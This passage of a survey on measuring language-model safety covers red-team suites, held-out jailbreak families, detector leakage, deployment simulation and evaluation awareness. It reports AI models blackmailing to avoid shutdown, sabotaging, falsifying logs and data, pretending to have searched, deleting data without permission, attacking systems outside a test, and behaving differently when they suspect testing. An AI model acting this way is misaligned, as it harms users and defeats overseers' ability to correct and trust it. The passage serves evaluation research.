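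In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested how much such estimates depend on the source of the prompts. They used random strings of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as prompts and studied runaway responses of at least 20,000 tokens. To reach rare cases, they kept the tenth of the prompts with the longest responses, generated variations on them and repeated the process. They then multiplied the shares from each stage, which gave an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, for one Nvidia model.

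That figure came from prompts built with the token embeddings of a small Qwen model. When the researchers used the Nvidia model's own embeddings, the rate was 54.5%. Across the models they tested, changing the source of the embeddings changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The size of this effect may not carry over to red-team suites, because random strings differ greatly from real attacks and an overlong response is a different fault from harmful help. But the failure rate depended heavily on the source of the prompts even though the model and the definition of failure stayed the same, and Jones and colleagues' method assumes that this source does not change.

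## Testing on attacks of kinds the model was not prepared for

To test whether a model resists new kinds of attack, a tester needs prompts from a different source than the suite's. The usual method is to hold out some prompt families, which the developer keeps out of training and the tester keeps out of test development. The tester then compares the model's failure rate on those families with its rate on familiar ones.

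### Running a held-out test

1. Choose the feature to generalise over, such as the attack technique, and keep everything else the same. If the held-out prompts use new techniques and also ask for new things, no one can tell which change caused a difference.
2. Put each family entirely on one side. A random split of prompts would leave versions of the same attack on both sides.
3. Keep the held-out families away from training, and also from decisions about the judge, the settings and which version of the model to release.
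4. Measure both sets with the same judge and the same number of attempts, before and after training if possible.
5. Report both rates and the gap between them, with a margin of error that treats each family as one draw.

Suppose a developer trains a model against ten techniques and holds out five others, and the tester applies all 15 to the same 50 requests.

| | Ten techniques used in training | Five held-out techniques |
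|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before training | 20% | 15% |
| Failure rate after training | 2% | 12% |

The gap after training is 10 percentage points. The first row shows that the held-out techniques were slightly easier to resist before training, so their difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Training removed nine-tenths of the failures on the familiar techniques but only a fifth of those on the held-out techniques, so very little of the improvement carried over.

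The gap is also uncertain. Suppose the model's failure rates on the five held-out techniques after training are 0%, 2%, 4%, 14% and 40%. If the 250 prompts were independent, the standard error of their average would be 2.1 points. If the five techniques are treated as the independent units instead, it is 7.4 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily come from which five techniques were chosen. The tester should publish all five rates, since the 40% is probably the most useful number in the experiment.

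If the developer sees the 40% result and trains against that technique, the family is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new one.

Outside testers rarely know what a developer used in training, so they have to rely on attacks that are newer than the model or unpublished. Researchers who train their own detectors, programs that flag attack prompts (often before the model answers), control the training data. Retraining a detector takes little compute, so they can do it many times, leaving out a different family of attacks each time. Much of the evidence on held-out families therefore concerns detectors and applies only indirectly to a model's own refusals.

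Held-out sets can differ from the training data to a small or a large degree:

| What is new | What stays the same | What a large gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the prompt | The request and its meaning | The response depends on form as well as content |
| The attack technique | The requests | The defence is specific to the techniques used in training |
| The whole situation | Only the general kind of misbehaviour | Training changed behaviour in one setting and not more widely |

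### Rewrites that keep the meaning

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for rewrites. A model meets it if a safe response to one version of a prompt guarantees a safe response to every other version with the same meaning. They tested this with matched sets of prompts. One set presented the same text in a single message or over several turns. Another put the same words in one image or split them across several.

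On average, text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% over several turns. The difference was larger for images, at 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several. These averages understate much of the effect, because different attacks worked in different forms. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. When the attack asked for an answer in Welsh, an early version of GPT-4 failed 58% of the time with a single message but 4% with several turns.

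Randomness in the model's answers can produce some of this pattern. If every attack has a 50% chance of working in each form and the tester tries each form once, two-thirds of the attacks that work at all will work in only one. But those attacks would be divided about evenly between the two forms, so randomness doesn't explain a split as lopsided as 41.7% to 8.3%.

A low failure rate on an unusual form of attack may also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt. Attacks that used images succeeded 8.6% of the time in Welsh and Tamil and 22.4% of the time in English. However, the models correctly understood only 2.8% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in images, compared with 44.8% of those in text.

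Broomfield and colleagues also built a defence that has the model rewrite each incoming prompt as a plain English instruction and blocks the original if the model refuses the rewrite. Against two of the strongest image attacks on GPT-4o, this lowered the attacks' success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o could evidently recognise most of the requests in these attacks as harmful once they were in a familiar form. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may handle these forms better.

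An earlier benchmark, *SG-Bench* (2024), varied the task as well as the wording. It tested harmful requests in plain and disguised form, and also asked models to judge whether content was safe, either directly or through multiple-choice questions. Seven further sets added common prompting methods, such as assigning the model a role, giving it worked examples or asking it to reason step by step. Across 13 models, *SG-Bench* found that safety depended heavily on the type of prompt. Most models were also worse at judging whether content was safe than at responding safely.

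The MLCommons benchmark also pairs plain and disguised requests. The disguises raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests, perhaps because they recognised the attack technique rather than the harmful content. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to do this. Testers can check for it by disguising harmless requests in the same ways, since such a model would refuse those too.

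### New techniques on old requests

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied whether successful attacks show the same signs across techniques. They built a set of 10,800 attack attempts from 300 requests and 35 techniques, and ran it on five open-weight models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed.

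When the test attacks used the same techniques as the training attacks, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful techniques in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out technique was typically below 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which the probes did consistently better.

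Accuracy below 50% means that what predicted success for some techniques predicted failure for another. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different techniques exploit different features of a prompt. In the earlier steering experiment, a correction derived from one cluster of techniques also helped against others, which suggested a shared mechanism. Both can be true if techniques share part of their mechanism, but not enough for a probe trained on some techniques to predict success on another.

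Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AUROC* that a detector can score well overall and still fail completely on one family of attacks. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity, using four models and twelve attack families. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To use a detector in practice, though, someone has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm.

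One detector had an AUC of 0.918 for a family of attacks that add a template and a suffix to the request. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary users' prompts, it caught 0.2% of those attacks on Llama 3. Nearly all the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but fell just short of the threshold. To check that this didn't depend on one unusual request, the researchers applied the same construction to 850 different requests. The detector caught 0.7% of these attacks with the suffix and 96.9% without it.

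This detector compares each prompt with a bank of harmful and harmless examples, so the researchers could test the effect of preparing for a particular attack. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful examples with attacks of the missed family, none of which appeared in the test. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Swapping in ordinary harmful prompts instead had much smaller effects. A developer who tries to improve detection of the worst family in a suite should therefore retest all the others.

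Some defences do much better on unfamiliar techniques. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that adjusts selected components of a model. Trained only on undisguised harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two kinds of attack to the training data gave almost the same result, 96.58%. This is consistent with the defence responding to harmful content and largely ignoring the disguise. It also refused about 10% of harmless prompts in a test for excessive caution, and this rate hardly changed with the training data. As the detector results show, one family of attacks can still get through even when the average rejection rate is near 96%.

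*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result for a detector of attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which may make them easier to generalise across than attacks that ask for hundreds of different harmful things. The researchers also drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection, so the detector may have scored well partly by recognising prompts from that collection.

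### How information leaks between the sets

A classifier can learn to recognise a prompt's source instead of the request it contains. Suppose every harmless prompt in a collection is a business email and every attack is role play. A detector that only recognises emails will get a perfect score, even if no prompt appears in both training and testing.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the size of this effect. He combined 18 datasets, containing 105,000 prompts, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models. For one of these models, the AUC was 0.996 when he split the prompts at random into training and test sets. When he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

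The official test sets didn't reveal the problem. Six of the datasets came with one, and the classifier's AUC on those test sets was 0.997 because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Accuracy on these test sets was between 1.2 and 25.4 points higher than when the whole dataset was left out of training.

Fomin looked for the cause in two ways. He trained another classifier to say which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Since several datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, identifying the source often gave away the answer. He also checked whether the features that the attack classifier relied on stayed useful when he removed a dataset:

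retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of (feature's weight without that dataset / feature's weight with all of them)

A feature with a retention near 1 is about equally useful whichever dataset is missing. A retention near or below 0 means that the feature's usefulness depends on one particular dataset, which was the case for between 28% and 44% of the most important features. Reweighting the data and several other standard remedies did not close the gap.

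The builder of a prompt suite can check whether a simple classifier can identify a prompt's family from its length or formatting. If it can, a model could learn to refuse on the same basis. The remedy is to hold out whole sources of both harmless and harmful prompts.

Contamination is a more direct form of leakage, in which the test prompts themselves, or close copies, end up in the training data. It usually shows up as a high score on a public test and a much lower one on fresh prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a widely used detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On 200 JailbreakBench prompts that were new to it, the detector's F1 was 0.000, which means it caught none of the attacks. Memorisation is one explanation.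 Another is that the second test measured a different task, because the detector was designed to catch prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models (language models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe) on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and the smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the models' training data.

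Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that let every prompt through would be right on 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, a gap of 31 points unrelated to contamination. But the mix can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop. Even on the assumptions most favourable to that explanation, Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

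The new prompts may also have been harder. Many presented a harmful request as academic research or a business task, which is difficult to judge even for a model that has never seen the public prompts. There were only 145 new prompts, which Young says gives a margin of error of 8.2 points. To separate contamination from difficulty, someone would need to write fresh prompts of the same kinds as the public ones, as researchers did when they rebuilt ImageNet.

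### Private test sets

Keeping the test private is the simplest protection against contamination. AILuminate, the general safety benchmark on which the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark builds, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. If the two sets are similar, comparing scores on them can also help detect contamination, because a model trained on the practice prompts should do noticeably better on those than on the official ones.

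MLCommons keeps secret the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, the finished prompts and the code that produces them. It publishes its scheme for classifying attacks and lets authorised auditors see the rest. Maple and colleagues explain that publishing the prompts could help attackers and could let developers train against them. Developers can also tune a model to satisfy a published judge, so MLCommons withholds parts of its judge too.

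As with Gray Swan's private items, developers can still train against the same techniques using public sources. A good score on the private prompts is stronger evidence than a good score on public ones that the model resists new prompts of familiar kinds. But showing that it resists new kinds of attack still requires testing it with techniques the developer hasn't seen.

### Why rankings can carry over when rates do not

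In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that results on one kind of attack can predict results on others. They ran six published attack methods on 33 open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests. Together the methods produced 727 attack prompts for each request, or over 7 million attempts across all models. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of the 727 prompts worked.

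They then tried to predict the results with tests that took much less computing time. The simplest was to send each plain request once and record the model's most likely answer. This took about one second per request, while the full set of attacks took almost half an hour.

Models from different families ranked in nearly the same order on the plain-request test as on the full set of attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Two other tests that also take little compute had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. One starts the model's answer with a few compliant words, and the other manipulates the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

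The failure rates themselves did not match between plain requests and the full attack. Most models failed on fewer than 5% of the plain requests, and the exceptions were models that failed on almost everything under the full attack. Beyer and colleagues report linear correlations of up to 0.87 for tests that need little compute, but the correlation for plain requests was low because the relationship isn't a straight line.

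A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three models have a 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.5% chance of failing on each of 727 independent attempts. The chance of at least one failure per request is then 14%, 52% and 97%. The models rank in the same order, but rates that were all close to zero are now far apart. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally strong, so the exact figures mean little. But a tester who sees a 2% failure rate on plain requests can't conclude that the model would resist a determined attacker 98% of the time.

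The plain-request test also needs enough prompts to separate the models. With fewer than about 50 prompts, it ranked models less well than the test that manipulates the prompt's internal numbers, because robust models often had no failures. A model that fails on 0.5% of plain requests has a 78% chance of passing all 50 prompts in a set of 50, and a 22% chance of passing all 300 in a set of 300. As models improve, ranking them will require larger sets.

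How far this result extends is uncertain. Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and several were versions of one Llama model from different stages of the same safety training. Both sets of tests used the same 300 requests and judges, so the study tested generalisation to new techniques, not new requests. Broomfield and colleagues' results suggest that model rankings may not hold when the form of the prompt changes more drastically. On plain text, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed on 3% of requests and GPT-4o on 10%. When the same requests came as a single image, Gemini failed on 72% and GPT-4o on 13%.

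### Training on the test, and on something quite different

The clearest comparison of how different training data generalise to new situations comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. This happened in fictional scenarios where the model worked on its own with access to email and other tools. The researchers measured misbehaviour in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Each is a honeypot, a situation that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. Most experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not have learned about the blackmail scenario in pretraining because Anthropic published it afterwards.

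The researchers first trained the model on scenarios like those in the test. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then gave the model extra instructions while it generated the assistant's responses, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still refused the bait, but was more likely to explain why in ethical terms. The rate fell to about 3% after training on these responses, and to about 1% with a larger set of the same kind.

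For comparison, the researchers built a dataset of ordinary conversations in which the user, not the assistant, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant has no tools and gives careful advice about the user's ethical dilemma.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, assistant declines | about 30 million | 15% |
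| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows had nearly the same scores on the honeypot test but behaved differently elsewhere. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on either the small or the large set of scenarios.

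Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. They still consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix.

They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

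The advice data was unlike the test, but it also needed a final rewrite to work. A model drafted each response and then rewrote it to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour after training was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The researchers think the data worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

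Other data that didn't resemble the test also helped. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed to training conversations that contained harmful requests. Scores on the honeypots improved faster during training as a result. Both results support the view that variety in safety training helps it generalise.

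These are a company's tests of its own models, and other developers may get different results with different training methods. The researchers also tried many versions of the training data while watching the honeypot scores, so the honeypots influenced development even when the data looked nothing like them. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence of generalisation. But it covers a finite list of problems, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations it doesn't include. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

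## Comparing suite results with behaviour in real use

Held-out families show whether a defence works against unfamiliar attacks, but someone still chose those attacks because they were difficult. Most chatbot users never send anything like them. To estimate how often a model misbehaves in use, a tester also needs to know what users send and how often they send it.

### Why a suite's rate does not bound the rate in use

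The failure rate in use is a weighted average over every kind of conversation:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of use × failure rate for that kind)

A suite's score is an average weighted by how many prompts of each kind the builder included, while the failure rate in use depends on how often users send each kind. Suppose a model refuses all 500 attack prompts in a suite but gives harmful advice in 30% of long conversations with distressed users. If one conversation in 20 is of that kind, the failure rate in use is at least 1.5%. The suite result gives an upper bound of 0.6%, but only for prompts like those in the suite. A suite can also overstate the failure rate in use. A model that fails on 40% of attack prompts may fail very rarely in use if hardly anyone sends such prompts.

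Kaur notes that a model's failures may all be on kinds of prompts that users often send but the suite almost never includes. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity, measured with sentence embeddings, was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A method based on distinctive words gave almost the same figures, 0.18 and 0.057. By two other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so they are not two samples of the same population.

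Some gap is unavoidable, since prompts about crime will always resemble one another more than they resemble a mix of queries about homework and recipes. Kaur also points out that the queries represent ordinary use. A suite can be far from ordinary use and still close to what attackers send, as its builder intends. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could show whether the suites are close to it, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing suites.

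### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer with access to its users' conversations can take the weights from them. OpenAI tried this on its GPT-5 series, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
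2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grading model check every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

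The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviours, including forms of forbidden content, such as harassment, and forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

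### The comparison with Challenging Prompts

OpenAI already had a suite called Challenging Prompts, which it uses in launch decisions and in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). The suite consists of real users' prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, so it has the selection bias of any set of prompts chosen for their success. The results for hateful content show how loosely its failure rate relates to the rate in use:

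| Model | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Suite rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | about 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |

No fixed factor converts the suite's failure rate into the rate in use. GPT-5.4 failed half as often as GPT-5 on the suite but more than three times as often in use. Users' conversations and OpenAI's instructions to the models also changed over those months, so the change in models may not explain all of that rise. From each model to the next, however, the two rates moved in the same direction.

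Williams and colleagues checked the direction of change for nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases, 27 changes in all. In 13 of them, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Over all 27 changes, simulation correctly predicted 20 and Challenging Prompts 16.

Three of the suite's six wrong predictions about large changes were for extremist content. The suite's failure rate there was 0.0% for every model, so it predicted no change each time, while the rate in use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 10 large changes and the suite correctly predicted 7. For changes of any size, the counts were 17 and 16 out of 24. Most of the suite's disadvantage therefore came from extremist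 content, where harder prompts might have produced some failures and allowed it to detect changes.

Simulation also forecasts the rate itself, which the suite can do only with a formula fitted to earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflected this would correlate well.

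### Results that weaken the case for simulation

The most careful test was on GPT-5.4, for which the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules. They compared simulation with the simplest forecast, that each behaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (*p* = 0.66; a value below 0.05 normally counts as evidence of an improvement).

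Simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This subset favours simulation, because a forecast of no change does badly wherever the rate changed a lot. Nobody knows before release which rates those will be. But developers most need to know about large changes, and a forecast of no change can never predict one.

Simulation came closer to the outcomes than the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of content (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the suite's estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before any of them looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before release were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

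The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A developer can run the same check before a release, using the model already in service.

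Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and their automated search found it when they later ran the search on a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

A good match between forecast and outcome doesn't prove either is right, because the same grader produced both. If it wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, it adds 10 cases per 100,000 to each, which is more than the total reported rate for several of the behaviours. *GPT 5.5* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, describes a related problem with a later model. On conversations like those in real use, the measured rates of pretending to be human and of giving overconfident answers rose, and OpenAI suspected false alarms. The blogger thinks a developer should assume the worst until it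 has checked.

All these results come from a company studying its own products, with data that outsiders can't see. To test what an outside auditor could do, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use these forecasts to spot large differences between models, but not to certify a rate.

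Simulation also can't replace adversarial suites for rare and severe failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. In its summary, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and calls it "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing. Statistical extrapolation might extend the range somewhat, if the rare failures resemble the near misses in the sample.

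### When a model can tell it is being tested

Even a suite with a perfect mixture of prompts could mislead if the model recognises it as a test. This evaluation awareness can bias results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

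Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. They also searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

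| Source of the conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

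When asked, the model could identify almost every test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but it mentioned being tested much less often unprompted. The 26.8% awareness rate for scheming comes almost entirely from one of 15 sets of scenarios, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations and had a rate of 43.7%. Eight of the other sets had a rate of zero. An awareness rate, like a failure rate, therefore depends on which sets of scenarios the suite's builder includes.

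The comparison didn't include Challenging Prompts. Those prompts came from real users, so they should contain fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios. Such signs are probably most of a problem in elaborate scenarios like those Petri builds, and in any suite with a recognisable template.

Testers using a red-team suite also need to distinguish between a model recognising a test and recognising an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during its developer's safety tests with how often it did so on prompts from real use. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes stated that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developer thinks this may be a useful habit. A model that refuses because it has noticed an attack should also refuse a real attacker, but one that refuses because it has noticed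 a test might not. If the judge counts both as awareness, testers can't use its results to determine which one produced the refusal.

Ordinary training can increase a model's awareness of being tested without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, examined versions of o3 from a stage of training that rewarded it for solving hard tasks, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Misbehaviour did not fall as this reasoning increased, and in many of the tests it stayed high or rose.

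Later safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming dropped from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. In real ChatGPT use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of replies. If a model behaves well mainly because it expects someone to check, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to the many conversations where it doesn't expect that.

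Studies disagree on how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier experiments in which it affected how often o3 misbehaved. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts, and another in which stated awareness had limited effect. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8, but considered the trend worth watching.

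Searching a model's reasoning can also miss its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always state this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in six models' internal activity, using probes that could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUC above 0.7. This internal difference doesn't prove that a model acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore recommends that any claim about safety specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

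### Newer figures from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still reports results on Challenging Prompts, with a warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also includes a forecast from simulation, this time for coding agents inside OpenAI. The company had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final turn of 54,218 of its employees' past tasks. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so neither model could damage live systems.

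Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks), such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the tasks are independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety for customers, whose tasks differ from its employees' tasks.

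The simulation was also less convincing to Astra than the earlier one had been to GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that a mixture of models produced the original traffic, and puts more weight on a test in which a judge tried to pick the real version of a task from a pair. The judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The drop in serious flags remained, at about 57%, when OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had shown evaluation awareness.

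Outside testers found behaviour that a sample of office coding tasks would be unlikely to contain. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, these results overstate the danger.

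Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs of one scenario. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

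### Choosing between a representative sample and an adversarial suite

A tester can decide by working out how many failures a representative sample would contain:

expected failures = failure rate that would matter × number of conversations in the sample

If a tester wants to know how common a behaviour is and expects it to appear at least 10 times in a representative sample, that sample is a better choice than an adversarial suite. Williams and colleagues assume that their search would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times, which in 200,000 conversations means a rate of at least one in 20,000. If the tester expects fewer than three appearances, a sample with no failures proves little, and the tester should either enlarge the sample or search for failures with an adversarial suite.

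The adversarial suite is also the right choice when a single failure would be unacceptable or when people will try to cause one, regardless of how many failures are expected. If one conversation in 10,000 is a serious attack, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains about ten, far too few to test a defence.

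## Deciding whether the results show a disposition

Simulated conversations can forecast how often a model will misbehave in deployment without explaining why. Anyone who calls a model deceptive or power-seeking is claiming that it has a disposition, meaning a stable tendency that causes the failures.

### What it means to have a disposition

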